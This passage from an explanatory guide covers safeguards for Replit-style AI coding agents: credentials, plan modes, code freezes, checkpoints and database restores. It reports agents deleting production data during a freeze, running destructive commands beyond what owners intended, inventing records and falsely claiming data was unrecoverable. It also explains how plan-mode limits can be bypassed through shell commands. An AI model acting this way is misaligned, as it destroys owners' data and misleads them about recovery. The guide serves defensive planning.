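If the address in the first line belongs to the production database, the agent's tests change live data. If it belongs to the development database, the published app saves its customers' records there, where the agent can delete them. The app appears to work in both cases. Replit tells owners of older apps to replace such strings with the variable. The password remains in earlier versions of the code after the line is deleted, so an owner who finds a production string should also generate a new password, which Replit allows.

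Live keys for other services are a less obvious gap. Payment companies such as Stripe issue test keys, which simulate payments, and live keys, which move money. Suppose an agent is building a refund button in a workspace that contains the live key. It needs a payment to test the button, and the live key lets it look up a real one. The agent could then refund a customer who never asked for it, even if the app's development and production databases are separate. Similarly, an agent with a live email key could email real people if the development database contains their addresses, perhaps because the owner copied them in to make testing realistic. Restoring the database would not undo those emails.

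Masad's claim was worded to cover a database, but a company's live data is usually spread over several services. When PocketOS went back to its old backup, Crane found that Stripe was still billing his newest customers, who had no accounts in PocketOS. An agent that cancelled those subscriptions with a live key would have damaged customer records without touching the production database.

Replit's publishing settings list the published app's secrets separately, so an owner can apparently keep the live payment key there and give the workspace a test key. The owner has to know that both kinds of key exist. One who doesn't may paste in whichever key the payment company displays first, and the database settings do not warn them if it is the wrong one.

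### Listing what an agent can reach

An owner can test premise 3 by listing everything the agent can reach. The search for credentials should start with environment variables, Secrets, and the project's files, including their earlier versions. If the agent runs on a personal computer, the search should also cover every folder it can read, including the settings files where command-line tools save logins. Crane's token was in a file unrelated to the task, so a search of only the relevant files would have missed it. The list should also include connected tools, because an agent can use a service through a logged-in tool without seeing a password.

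The owner then has to find out what each credential allows. A credential's name and original purpose are poor guides, so it is better to check with the service that issued it. Railway's documentation gives harmless queries that show a token's scope. The query `query { me { name email } }` works with an account token but not with a workspace or project token, while `query { projectToken { projectId environmentId } }` identifies the single environment that a project token covers. If Crane had run the first query with the token in his file, it would have returned his name and email address, a sign that the token could do whatever he could do.

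Railway returns status code 200, which normally signals success, even when it denies a request, and puts the refusal in the body of the response. A test that checked only the status code would report that a token had access when it had none.

For each thing a credential can change, the owner also has to ask what else depends on it. A volume may hold backups, and a Terraform file may cover another site. For an invented Replit app that takes bookings, the finished list might look like this:

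| Found in the agent's workspace | What it can change | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| `DATABASE_URL`, set by Replit | The development database | None needed |
| Connection string for Supabase, also used by the published app | Live customer records | A second Supabase database for development |
| Live payment key | Charges, refunds and subscriptions | A test key in the workspace |
| Email key | Messages to any address | A test service that does not deliver mail |
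| Hosting token created for domains | Possibly everything in the hosting account | Revoke it, or create one with less authority |

A script that prints the names and locations of likely credentials, but not their values, is a safer way to list them than asking the agent. The agent can search many files quickly, but it may miss some credentials, and any password it reads enters the conversation. Once the list is made, the owner should check each credential with the service that issued it.

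#### What an inventory can miss

An inventory can show that premise 3 is false much more easily than it can show that it is true. One live key settles the matter, while an empty list may only mean that the search was poor. Suppose that a laptop has 12 credentials on it and the owner has a 95% chance of noticing each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 12 is

$$0.95^{12}\approx 0.54$$

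so an owner who searches fairly well would still overlook at least one almost half the time. PocketOS needed only one.

Credentials can also give indirect access to production. Railway can deploy a service automatically whenever someone adds code to a chosen branch on GitHub, a site where teams store their code. An agent that can add code to that branch with a GitHub token can therefore change the live app without a hosting or database password. An inventory that listed the token as "access to the code" would be accurate but would omit this access to production.

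Documentation can also mislead, as Railway's did by describing a 48-hour recovery period that did not apply to volumes deleted through the API. To check this, an owner would have had to delete a volume in a throwaway project through the API and try to recover it. Few people will do that for every service they use. The list also goes out of date whenever somebody adds a key, connects a tool or copies an app.

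Running the agent in a fresh container with no credentials is usually better than searching an existing workspace for every credential it holds. The owner adds only the credentials the task requires, so the inventory is the list of what they added. This applies the fail-safe default to a whole workspace. It would have protected PocketOS even if nobody knew the token's scope, because the file containing the token would not have been there.

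With this approach, agents stop more often to ask for access, and a tired owner may respond by adding the most powerful key available. It also doesn't help when the task itself needs a credential with too much authority, as Crane's domain work did. In that case, the hosting company has to offer a narrower credential, or a person has to do the job without the agent.

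## Planning-only modes and enforced code freezes

Even after removing every live credential from the workspace, an owner may want the agent to stop changing things for a while, for example during a launch or while an important customer tries the app. Lemkin wanted this in July 2025, and Masad promised a planning-only mode in reply. Replit released one that September, but it stops only some of the changes people want stopped during a freeze.

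### What a freeze can cover

An *edit freeze* prohibits changes to the code. A *release freeze* prohibits publishing a new version, though work on the next one can continue in development. A *data freeze* prohibits changes to live records except through normal use of the published app, because users could not, for example, make a booking if the database blocked every change.

An agent can obey one kind of freeze and break another. Running `npm run db:push` does not edit any files, so an agent could obey an edit freeze and still destroy a live table if development and production shared a database. With separate databases, an agent could rewrite the whole app during a release freeze without customers noticing.

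Lemkin's freeze presumably covered running commands as well as changing code. Tom's Hardware quotes his directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and he later called it a "code and action freeze" in a question to the agent. Because the directive allowed changes with permission, he was asking for something closer to approval of each change than a complete stop.

Replit's measures each enforce part of this.

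| Replit's measure | Edit freeze | Release freeze | Data freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | No | No | Yes, unless the agent has another route to live data |
| Plan mode | Yes, while it is on | No, the owner can still publish earlier work | Only against the agent's own commands, while it is on |
| Owner's control of publishing | No | Yes, if the owner publishes nothing and has not automated it | Only against changes that arrive by publishing |

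Of these safeguards, only separating development from production works when the owner does nothing. None of them stops code that is already live, such as a nightly routine that deletes inactive customers.

### How Plan mode works

Replit's release notes *September 5, 2025* (2025) introduced Plan mode, which lets users ask questions, brainstorm and prepare a to-do list for the agent to carry out later. In this mode, the agent can inspect the project's files, search documentation and answer questions about the code, according to the technology writer Paul Sawers in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (2025). It produces text, such as a comparison of two approaches or an ordered list of tasks. Replit says that it does this "without modifying your project's code or data".

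If an owner asks how customers might cancel a booking, the agent in Build mode, the default, may treat the question as a request and start editing. Sawers quotes a user who had lost count of how often the agent would "fly off to develop it" after such a question. In Plan mode, the agent should instead reply with a list of proposed changes, such as adding a column for cancelled bookings and a button, and changing the confirmation email.

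The owner starts the work by approving the plan. In an August 2026 version of Replit's *Plan Mode* instructions, the owner clicked "Start building" and the agent switched to Build mode automatically. Replit later offered two buttons for projects that already had a checkpoint. "Build here" starts the work in the current session, and "Build in background" runs it as a separate task. Background changes wait for the owner's review unless the owner has turned on "Automatically apply changes". An owner can also turn the Plan toggle off and type a new request.

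Approving a plan gives the agent a lot of freedom. If one item is "clean up the customer table", the agent might reformat phone numbers or delete what look like duplicate customers, and in a sense the owner has approved either one. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin use the Replit deletion as an example and recommend that an approval cover "one exact effect", "never a goal". With Replit's buttons, the owner approves something closer to a goal.

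The same is true of other products. In a course on plan mode for its own agent, Anthropic advises developers to update the written plan when the implementation departs from it, so it evidently expects departures. Replit tells users to test the result and compare it with the agreed plan. This is good advice, but users make that comparison after the agent has made the change.

### Whether software or the model enforces the limit

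A planning mode can prevent edits by withholding the editing tools from the model, or it can leave the tools available and instruct the model not to use them. The two designs look the same to a user unless the model edits despite the instruction.

Removing the editing tool is not enough if the agent can still run commands in a shell:

```sh
cat schema.ts        # reads a file
: > schema.ts        # empties the same file
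npm run db:push      # changes the database
```

All three commands go through the same tool. To enforce a planning mode, the software has to block the agent's access to the shell, allow only certain commands, or run commands where they cannot alter the project.

Replit's documentation does not make clear which design the company uses. *Plan vs. Build Mode* describes code changes in Plan mode as "None—read-only" and says the agent won't change the owner's files. This describes the intended result but not the mechanism. Sawers writes that turning on Plan mode "disables the AI's ability to make code changes". That suggests Replit withdraws tools, but he may only be paraphrasing the company's description.

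When Plan mode launched, a user asked the agent about it. According to Steve, in *New agent Build & Plan modes*, the agent replied that the mode was "NOT 100% guaranteed" to prevent code changes and relied on human oversight rather than a technical restriction for safety. Steve concluded that the mode was too dangerous to use.

The agent's answer is weak evidence. It also wrongly claimed that planning was free. Replit charges for it, and a user quoted by Sawers paid 4 cents to ask what their app did. The agent had earlier told Steve that Plan mode involved "no actual file modifications", and raised the doubt only when he asked for a 100% guarantee. However, it was right that the documentation contains no promise of a technical restriction.

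An owner could partly test whether Plan mode's limit is enforced by asking the agent, in that mode, to create an empty file in a throwaway project. If the file appeared, the limit would not be enforced. If the agent refused in its own words, that would prove little, as in the test of its access to production.

Continue.dev, which makes a coding assistant for use on a developer's own computer, is more explicit about its plan mode. *From vibe coding to vibe planning* (Sawers, 2025) quotes Brian Douglas, the company's head of developer experience, as saying that the mode works by "restricting tool access to read-only operations". It sits between Chat mode, which has no tools, and Agent mode, which has all of them. This is the stronger design, provided that Continue.dev has correctly identified which operations are read-only.

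Sawers similarly describes the plan mode that Anthropic added to Claude Code in June 2025. It gives the agent read-only and research functions, such as viewing files, searching files and the web, and managing a task list. That also sounds like a restriction on tools, although he does not explain what happens to shell commands. Developers press Shift+Tab twice to turn the mode on and once to turn it off.

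Before these modes existed, people relied on instructions. Wilfred Kasekende, who writes about Claude Code, used to add "Do not code, just make suggestions" to his requests and says this generally worked. A Replit user found that asking for a plan as a text file "almost always" produced the file and no other changes. Both accounts suggest that an instruction is often enough for brainstorming, but during a freeze the owner also has to worry about the times it fails.

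### Reports of changes during planning

Users have reported changes in Plan mode, but the reports are hard to interpret. In the forum thread *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI*, one user wrote, "In plan mode it is going off and making changes!" Others in the thread complained that they could not tell which mode they were in. The new button was labelled "Plan" in both modes, and only its colour, blue or white, showed which was on. One person using the phone app with an evening screen tint could not tell whether Plan mode was on.

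The user may therefore have been in Build mode without knowing it. Or the agent may have ignored an instruction, which would mean Replit does not enforce the limit in software. Replit does not appear to have confirmed a fault or announced a fix. The unclear button is a problem in either case, because an owner who wrongly thinks the agent cannot edit will be less careful about what they ask. The thread also includes complaints that the agent used to prompt users to switch to Build mode when it was ready, and that the new design only hinted at it.

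Replit has since moved away from a separate planning mode. By 19 November 2026, it had revised its guide to say that the agent often proposes a plan "without a separate mode" and that the `/plan` command is an optional shortcut. Replit tells users to say explicitly if they want only a plan, without implementation. A page from 16 November still described the Plan toggle, so some customers may still have it.

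If the toggle is being removed, this is a step backwards for anyone who wanted a freeze, because owners would lose a visible control that is supposed to prevent edits. Asking the agent to plan first and wait is an instruction, as Lemkin's eleven warnings were. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget after the 2025 deletion that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone". The agent may still judge when to plan well enough for everyday work, and many users will prefer not to manage a toggle.

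### Lemkin's objection and the reply

SaaStr, Lemkin's company, doubted from the start that a planning mode would solve its problem. It wrote that the mode would have let the team keep asking questions during the freeze, but "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". It also argued that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible and that all vibe coding platforms still had this problem.

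SaaStr did not explain its doubt, but the obvious reason is that one switch back to building ends the protection. Suppose an owner sends 20 messages a day during a ten-day freeze and has the toggle in the wrong position for 1% of them. If the slips are independent, the chance of sending at least one message in Build mode is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

Most of those messages might do no harm, but the owner would probably have given the agent at least one chance to edit.

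Customers could reasonably have expected a freeze from the planning-only mode, because Masad offered it as an answer to the "code freeze" pain. In the same sentence, as quoted by The Stack, he described it as a way to "strategize without risking your codebase", which is a different promise. If the mode works as described, it does let customers plan safely, and it removes a common cause of unwanted edits, which is an agent treating a question as a request.

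Every freeze has to end, so it is reasonable that the owner can lift it. Lemkin complained that the agent broke the freeze while he still wanted it. If software enforced Plan mode and only he could turn it off, the mode would have prevented this for as long as he left it on.

Plan mode might not have saved his data. On the day of the deletion, he and the agent had been rewriting the app's core pages, which would have required Build mode. Plan mode would have helped only if he had switched to it after that work and before the destructive command.

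### What an enforced freeze would need

SaaStr asked for "immutable deployment controls" that block unauthorised changes whatever their source. For a Replit app, that would mean a lock on the whole project, which Replit's servers enforce and the agent has no means of lifting. A toggle beside the chat box is too narrow, because several things can now change or publish the same app. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, lists some of them:

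- Since September 2026, other companies' AI tools can update and publish a customer's apps through Replit's MCP server.
- Since October, an agent in one chat can find the owner's other projects and send tasks to them. The changes wait for review, and Replit says that nothing is published automatically.
- Also since October, a Monitoring Agent can investigate faults in a published app and attempt fixes. With an experimental setting called Auto-republish, it publishes the fixes that it has validated.

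Auto-republish matters most for a release freeze. Before it was introduced, an owner could keep a freeze by not clicking Publish. An owner who has turned the setting on has to turn it off, or a fix may go live during the freeze without review. A lock that covered only the Publish button would have the same gap as Railway's recovery period, which covered deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API.

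A useful lock would also need to allow exceptions, because a frozen app can still develop an urgent fault. If the checkout page breaks on the second day, for example, the owner should be able to approve one specific fix and have Replit check, just before applying it, that the project has not changed since the approval. The UT Austin slides recommend this kind of recheck, along with a record of every effect.

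This is awkward on Replit if the owner has frozen releases but let the agent keep editing, because publishing the checkout fix would also publish two days of unfinished work. An owner who expects to need urgent fixes should freeze edits too, or keep the new work in a separate copy of the app with its own database.

Replit does not appear to offer such a lock. The index of its documentation from late October 2026 lists no page on freezing or locking a project, and Replit does not mention such a feature in its announcements through November. In November it introduced Missions, in which a customer agrees on a budget and "approval boundaries" before agents start on a larger goal (Replit). The boundaries may limit what the agents can do, but Replit does not explain in the announcement who enforces them or whether they cover publishing.

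On the Enterprise plan, administrators can also control how their team publishes apps, and since September, members can request permission to publish publicly when a restriction stops them. Turning publishing off for everyone might serve as a release freeze, though it is unclear whether this would also block updates to an app that is already public.

Cloud Agents, which Replit announced for Enterprise customers on 30 October, come closer. They make changes in isolated sandboxes and submit them to the customer's own code repository as proposals for its engineers to review. The customer can then enforce a freeze by accepting no proposals, provided that the agent's account cannot accept them. A small business whose owner cannot code has neither the repository nor the engineers. For now, it has to create a freeze manually by turning off Auto-republish, disconnecting outside tools and not using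 the agent.

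## Restoring code and data after a mistaken change

Once a freeze ends and the agent resumes building, the owner needs a way to undo its mistakes. Replit had one before July 2025, and it restored Lemkin's data. Separate databases have since made it safer to undo a mistake in development, but undoing one in a live app now takes more steps and can erase real records.

### How Replit saves a checkpoint

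According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, the agent creates checkpoints automatically, for example when it finishes a feature or before it tries to fix a serious error. Each checkpoint holds the project's files, packages and settings, the conversation with the agent, and the contents of the database. It has to cover this much because restoring only the database tables would leave the agent's other changes in place. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes an agent that changes much more than database tables within a few steps of debugging a web app.

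Copying a whole project at every checkpoint would be slow and expensive. Replit avoids this with *copy-on-write* storage, in which a copy shares the original's data and the system stores a new piece only when something changes. In 2018 Replit chose btrfs, a Linux file system, for its customers' projects, partly because it supported copy-on-write snapshots. Replit engineers Connor Brewster and Luis Héctor Chávez described the current system in a December 2025 post, which Plushcap summarises in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*.

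Replit divides a project's disk into 16 MB chunks and keeps them in Google's cloud storage. According to Tiger Data, a database company, Replit never alters a chunk after storing it. A list called a *manifest* records which chunks make up the disk. A 10 GB disk, for example, has 640 chunks. When the agent edits a small file, Replit stores one new chunk that includes the edit, changes one entry in the manifest, and leaves the old chunk in place.

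To make a checkpoint, Replit copies the manifest, a list of the disk's 640 chunks, instead of copying all 10 GB of data. To restore the checkpoint, it replaces the current manifest with the saved one. If the agent has changed five chunks since the checkpoint, the two versions share the other 635. If the agent has deleted every file in the project, the saved manifest still lists all the old chunks, so the files come back. Recovery is guaranteed as long as the agent can't delete stored chunks or alter saved manifests, both of which are kept outside the disk it sees.

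Code history needs extra protection because agents use Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, and Git has commands that rewrite or discard history. An agent could also delete the folder that holds the history. Replit therefore keeps the history on a separate volume in append-only form, so software can add versions but not remove them. According to Plushcap, Replit had already announced in May 2025 that it was confining the agent at the operating-system level so that the agent could not accidentally erase key files.

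### App History, two months before the deletion

Replit could already restore databases when Lemkin's agent denied that this was possible. The company announced App History on 15 May 2025, and its release notes for the next day describe the feature as Replit "time travel". Customers could return to earlier code before then, and App History let them restore the database too, which matters because code written for one schema often fails on another.

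The feature used Neon's database branches. When a customer previewed a checkpoint from three days earlier, Neon created a branch of the database as it stood at that checkpoint, without copying the data, and started a temporary server for it. Replit then loaded the matching code and agent memory and built a temporary version of the app, which the customer could try without affecting the main app. If the customer decided to restore the checkpoint permanently, Replit made the branch the app's database. Neon typically kept seven days of history.

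In a published app, the preview and the live app used the same database, so a customer who rolled back everything to undo three days of the agent's work would also have removed three days of real users' records. Rolling back only the code would have kept those records, but could have left the old code running on a schema it did not fit. Masad's "one-click restore for your entire project state" suited Lemkin, who had lost his data and wanted all of it back, but it could have done more damage than the original mistake to a shop that was taking orders.

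### The routes back since the separation

Replit now has different procedures for the two databases, which Replit's *Data recovery* sets out.

| What went wrong | Way to undo it | What it restores | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad change in development | Rollback to a checkpoint | Files, development database and the agent's memory | Leaves production as it is |
| Lost or damaged production data | Point-in-time restore | The whole production database, as it was at a chosen second | Seven days back by default |
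| The same, with daily copies turned on | Scheduled backup | The whole production database, as it was at one time each day | Kept for 7 to 28 days, depending on the plan and setting |
| The owner removed the production database | Request to Replit's support staff | The removed database | Seven days from removal |

A *point-in-time restore* returns a database to its contents at a chosen past moment. *Point-in-time recovery*, by the database host PlanetScale, explains how this works in PostgreSQL. Before the database changes its data files, it records the change in a *write-ahead log*. The host saves this log continuously and periodically makes a full copy of the database. To return to 13:59, the host takes the last full copy made before then and replays the logged changes up to 13:59, which leaves out a deletion logged at 14:00.

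Replit has changed its rollback rules at least once. In June 2026 a rollback left the database unchanged unless the user selected "Database" under additional options, and the July version of Replit's *Data recovery* still told users to select it. By mid-November a rollback always included the development database.

The old default protected development data, which is seldom worth much, but could put live data at risk. If the agent had dropped the `phone` column in development and the owner rolled back without selecting "Database", the code would again expect the column, but the development database would still lack it. At the next publish, drizzle-kit would compare the development and production databases and propose dropping the column from production, although the owner thought they had undone that change. The warning at publishing might have caught this, but the new rule removes the mismatch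 that causes it.

If Replit never fully separated an older published app, and the app still stores its customers' records in the development database, a rollback that includes that database would presumably remove every record added since the checkpoint. Replit's assurance that a rollback "never touches your production database" is true but doesn't help such an app, because it has no separate production database.

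When development and production are properly separated, an owner can discard a week of the agent's bad work without losing any customer records, and can undo the rollback if it was a mistake, as long as nobody has made new changes since. Returning a live app's code and data to the same moment takes three steps: the owner restores the production database, rolls back to the matching checkpoint, and publishes again. Until the app is republished, the newer code runs on the older data.

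### A deleted table in a shop that keeps selling

Suppose an online shop takes 40 orders an hour, around the clock. The agent has dropped the table of customers' loyalty points in development. At 14:00 the owner, who does not understand the warning, approves a publish that drops the table in production too. Orders go into a different table, so the shop keeps selling, and nobody notices the loss until a customer complains at 17:00.

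For a dropped table, Replit directs owners to the point-in-time restore, which replaces the whole database. Restoring to 13:59 would bring back the loyalty points but erase the orders placed since then, about 120 over three hours at 40 an hour.

The *recovery point* is the latest moment whose data survives, in this case 13:59. The *recovery time* is how long the app takes to work properly again, measured from the damage, so it includes the three hours before the owner does anything. It can be half a day even if the restore itself takes only a few minutes.

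The owner can avoid the loss by copying the newer orders out first. The steps are easy for someone who knows SQL:

```sql
-- Before the restore: save the newer orders to a file
\copy (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE created_at >= '2026-11-10 13:59') TO 'orders.csv' CSV

-- After the restore: put them back
\copy orders FROM 'orders.csv' CSV

-- Move the order counter past the highest number in use
SELECT setval(pg_get_serial_sequence('orders', 'id'), (SELECT max(id) FROM orders));
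```

The last command matters because the restore also sets the order-number counter back to its earlier value. If order 5,000 was the last one before 13:59, the next customer after the restore would get number 5,001, which already belongs to one of the 120 orders in the file. The owner should also stop the shop before the first command, or any order that arrives between the copy and the restore will be lost. The query finds only new orders, so if somebody cancelled an older order at 15:30, the restore would make it active again.

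A better method is to restore into a separate copy and take only the missing table from it. Databricks' *Point-in-time restore* says that a restore in the company's PostgreSQL service normally creates a new branch with the old data and leaves the current data in place. The owner would copy the loyalty points from the branch while the shop kept running. Replit's instructions describe only a restore that replaces the live data. Its systems can evidently restore to a branch as well, since App History previewed old data on one and publishing tries migrations on one. Offering this to owners of live apps would help more than a longer retention window.

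| Method, with the deletion noticed at 17:00 | Recovery point | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore to 13:59, replacing the database | 13:59 | 120 |
| The same, after copying out the newer orders | 13:59 for most tables | None, if the copy is complete |
| Restore the previous midnight's backup | 00:00 | 680 |
| Restore to a separate copy and take back one table | 13:59 for the loyalty points only | None |

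Choosing the restore point is also harder than it looks, because after one restore on Replit, an owner can go back to an earlier point but not forward to a later one. An owner who isn't sure when the damage happened should therefore try the latest plausible moment first and work backwards. The restore dialog uses the owner's local time, whereas many logs use universal time. In winter, an owner in Berlin who saw a deletion logged at 13:00 universal time and restored to 12:59 local time would go back an hour too far and permanently lose another 40 orders.

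Restoring the production database does not bring the loyalty table back to the development schema, so the next publish would propose dropping the table again. The owner also has to roll back development or have the agent recreate the table there.

### Backups that the agent can delete

Backups can't restore data if they disappear along with it. In February 2026, a Terraform accident wiped Alexey Grigorev's course platform, and the nightly backups he relied on vanished from his account with the database. The platform served the courses of DataTalks.Club and held students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev described the accident, under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

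The "small setup mistake on a new laptop" to which Fortune (2026) traces the accident explains only the duplicates that Terraform created, not the deletion. The agent had unpacked an archive from Grigorev's old computer and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform. Grigorev had not noticed, so when the agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be a "cleaner and simpler" way to remove the duplicates, he let it continue.

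At about 11 p.m. he looked for the snapshot that Amazon made every night at 2 a.m. Amazon's event log showed that the backup had taken place, but he could not open it. Support staff later confirmed that the request from Terraform was to delete the database and all its snapshots. They also found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. He got it back exactly 24 hours after the deletion, following a move to a more expensive support contract, a call of up to an hour and an internal escalation.

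His recovery time was therefore about a day. His recovery point is less clear, since he does not say when Amazon made the surviving snapshot. If Amazon made it that morning, students' work from the 21 hours before the deletion would have been missing, although he reports that all the homework assignments were visible afterwards. Like PocketOS two months later, he got his data back from a provider's copy that he had no reason to expect.

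Grigorev then set up backups that Terraform does not manage and stored copies in a separate file service that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and at Amazon, though he notes that a person can still switch it off by command. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

The most instructive change is a daily restore test. Each night at about 3 a.m., a program builds a new database from the 2 a.m. backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. The program then stops the new database and keeps it until the next night as a spare that costs little and is almost ready to use. He would have learned from this test what a restore involves, and the spare might have survived a careless `destroy` command if Terraform's state file did not list it.

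Most of these measures still depend on one Amazon account. An agent with that account's full credentials could turn off the protections, empty the file store and delete the spare. To prevent this, Grigorev keeps agents from running such commands, and he is considering separate accounts for development and production on his next project. Separate accounts would protect the backups as long as the agent never got a login for the account that holds them.

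Neon stores the history used for Replit's point-in-time restores in a project that Replit administers, and Replit says that the agent cannot modify the production database. The backups are therefore outside the agent's ordinary reach, but anyone who can use the owner's account can apparently set the recovery window to "Disabled" or delete the whole database. An export saved with another company would survive either action, as well as the closure of the account.

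### Noticing in time

A backup helps only if the owner notices the damage before the provider deletes the backup. Replit's recovery window can be as short as six hours, and owners pay for the extra storage if they want a longer one. In September 2026, Replit added scheduled daily backups, which owners have to turn on. Replit suggests that a short window with daily backups will usually cost less than a long window.

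That combination costs less but can lose more data when something goes wrong. Suppose the shop's owner had chosen a six-hour window and noticed the missing loyalty points at 21:00 instead of 17:00. The window would reach back only to 15:00, an hour after the deletion, so the owner would have to replace the whole database with the midnight backup and lose 840 orders. With the default seven-day window, a restore to 13:59 would lose 280.

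Some damage takes much longer to notice than a missing table. If the agent's code miscalculated a tax that the owner checks only at the end of the month, the error could go unnoticed for 30 days, which is more than the longest restore window of 28 days. Restoring the whole database that late wouldn't be acceptable anyway, because it would erase a month of orders. The owner could use an old backup as a reference for correcting individual rows, but can't easily do so if every restore replaces the live data.

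Daily backups can also have gaps. Neon archives a production database after 24 hours without access, and Replit skips the backup while the database is archived. The gaps are harmless because an unused database doesn't change, but an owner who finds three days missing from the list could easily think the backups had failed.

Restoring a database can bring back earlier errors. Lemkin's agent had been adding invented people to the data before the deletion, so a restore to the minute before it would have brought them back along with the real executives. Restoring to a point before the inventions would also have undone any real work that came after them. No public account describes how he dealt with this, and the published counts of executives and companies do not show how many were real.

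### When the agent gives the damage report

Lemkin's agent had told him that his data could not be recovered, and SaaStr later wrote that this false information "nearly prevented data recovery". This is one of the most harmful false statements an agent can make after an accident, because a customer who believes it may do nothing until the recovery window closes. An agent that wrongly says nothing is missing delays the owner's search for lost data.

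A wrong account of the cause can also lead a user to restore to the wrong point in time. According to the reply that Lemkin posted, the agent ran `npm run db:push` after the database already appeared empty. If so, restoring to the moment before the push would have produced an empty database, and a user who believed the agent when it blamed the push might have concluded that the backup was useless.

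Masad's remedy was to make the agent search Replit's documentation. In late July 2025, Replit said it had improved how the agent consults the documentation before answering, according to Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. SaaStr expected the agent to propose a rollback on its own when a customer ran into trouble, and Replit's release notes, *August 8, 2025* (2025), include "rollback suggestions".

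An agent that has just read a page on rollbacks is much less likely to deny that they exist, which is the error Lemkin met. The page has to be current, though. An agent that relied on the July instructions in November 2026 would tell the user to select an option that a rollback no longer needed. Documentation also describes only how Replit's tools work in general. To find out which rows are missing from one customer's table, when they vanished or what removed them, the owner needs evidence that the model did not generate.

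The database itself is the best source. The owner can open the production tables in Replit's Database tool, or have the agent count the rows through its read-only access and read the query output instead of the agent's summary. After his restore, Grigorev found 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers, which is reassuring, but an earlier count would have shown whether any were missing. An owner who recorded the row count of each important table once a week would have an earlier figure to compare against.

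Row counts do not reveal invented rows, which make a table look more complete. Records held by another company are a better test, because the agent's mistakes in the database do not change them. In the shop, the payment company's list should contain one payment for every order. An order without a payment may be invented, and a payment without an order suggests a lost row. After a careless restore to 13:59, the list would show 120 payments without orders. It would often include the customers' details, and the owner could use it to rebuild what the restore had erased.

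A rollback returns the agent's conversation and memory to the checkpoint along with the files. The messages in which the agent described its mistake may no longer be visible, and the agent continues with no record of it, so it could well repeat the mistake if asked for the same feature again. Before rolling back, owners should save the conversation and write down the time of the damage. Afterwards, they should tell the agent what to avoid.

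### What no restore undoes

A restore changes only the app's own database. It does not recall a cancellation notice that the agent's code has sent to every customer, recover a mistaken refund, or stop an order that a supplier has already shipped.

Restoring can add to such problems, because the app loses its record of what it has done. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes this difficulty for programs that resume after a failure. If a payment succeeds but the program loses its record of it, repeating the program's steps cannot guarantee that the customer pays only once, so the payment company has to recognise the repeated request. The 120 customers in the shop have paid, but after a plain restore the shop has no record of who they are. A routine that charges for unfinished orders could charge some of them again.

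An idempotency key lets a payment company recognise a repeated payment after a restore, but only if the key survives the restore. Some apps build the key from the order number. If the restore returns the order counter to an earlier value, the next customer gets a number that has already been used, and the payment company might treat the new payment as a repeat of the old one.

Disclosure is even harder to reverse. If a faulty page showed customers' addresses to the public from 14:00 to 17:00, the owner could correct the page and restore the database to 13:59, but neither step would retrieve any addresses people had already copied. The owner would still have to tell the people affected.

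A restore also reverses changes that people made on purpose after the restore point. A customer who had replaced a leaked password would have the leaked one again. Someone who had closed their account would be back in the database, and someone who had unsubscribed would get the next newsletter. The owner has to find these changes and repeat them by hand, but after a full restore the database no longer contains any record of them.

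## When an agent needs real data to do its work

Restoring a backup cannot fix a fault that was in the data from the start, such as a customer record with a missing date. An agent confined to development may never encounter that fault, because its test customers all have dates. This is the strongest objection to strict separation, since an owner who can't get a fault fixed in development has a good reason to give the agent the production password.

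### An import that fails on one record

Suppose a gym with 40,000 members moves to a Replit app. The owner uploads the old membership list, and the app stores each line as text in a production table called `member_upload`. An import then turns every line into a member record. It uses this JavaScript to read the joining date:

```js
const joined = new Date(row.joined).toISOString();
```

One member signed up on paper years ago, and the old list has no join date for them. The import stops at that line with the error "Invalid time value". Because it saves either all the members or none, the new app has no members. In development, the agent runs the same code on 200 invented members, and it works every time.

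A good agent might guess the cause from the error message, but its own test could then mislead it. Suppose it adds an invented member whose date is `null`, the usual way to mark a missing value in a database. JavaScript turns `null` into 1 January 1970, so the import succeeds, and the agent could reasonably conclude that missing dates are not the problem. But the real record contains empty text, which JavaScript cannot turn into a date.

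A small dataset can hide faults too. If the import checks for duplicates by comparing every uploaded member with every other, 200 members need about 40,000 comparisons and 40,000 members need about 1.6 billion. Other faults appear only when people use the system at the same time, such as when two people book the last place in a class at the same moment. A full copy of the data would expose the slow comparison, but somebody would still have to simulate the bookings.

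Advice for beginners sometimes denies that this gap exists. Supabase's *The Vibe Coder's Guide to Supabase Environments* (prashant, 2025) tells readers to test with fake data and promises that "when a migration works in development, it will work in production". But a migration that adds a required column can succeed in development and then fail in Replit's trial run before publishing.

The simplest remedy gives the agent no access to live data. The agent can change the import so that it reports the line number and the kind of value that stopped it. The owner publishes the change, runs the import again and passes the agent the message "line 31,882: joining date is empty text", which reveals almost nothing about the member. This works well for faults that produce an error, but it is much less useful when the import finishes with wrong results, because nobody knows what it should report.

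### What read access exposes

Access to live data raises two concerns. *Integrity* means the data stays correct and complete, and *confidentiality* means only the right people and systems see it. The read replica that Replit opened to its agent in February 2026 protects integrity but gives up some confidentiality.

For the gym, a replica makes the diagnosis easy:

```sql
SELECT id FROM member_upload WHERE joined = '';
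```

This query returns one number. But the replica also permits a query for 100 complete rows, with 100 people's names, addresses and phone numbers, and an agent that doesn't yet suspect the dates might well run it to see what the data looks like.

Replit's own instructions lead to a small disclosure of this kind. Its suggested prompt for checking which database an app uses tells the agent to show the five newest rows in the app's main production table, which for the gym would probably be its five newest members. The prompt tells the agent not to show secret values, meaning passwords and keys, but doesn't mention customers' details.

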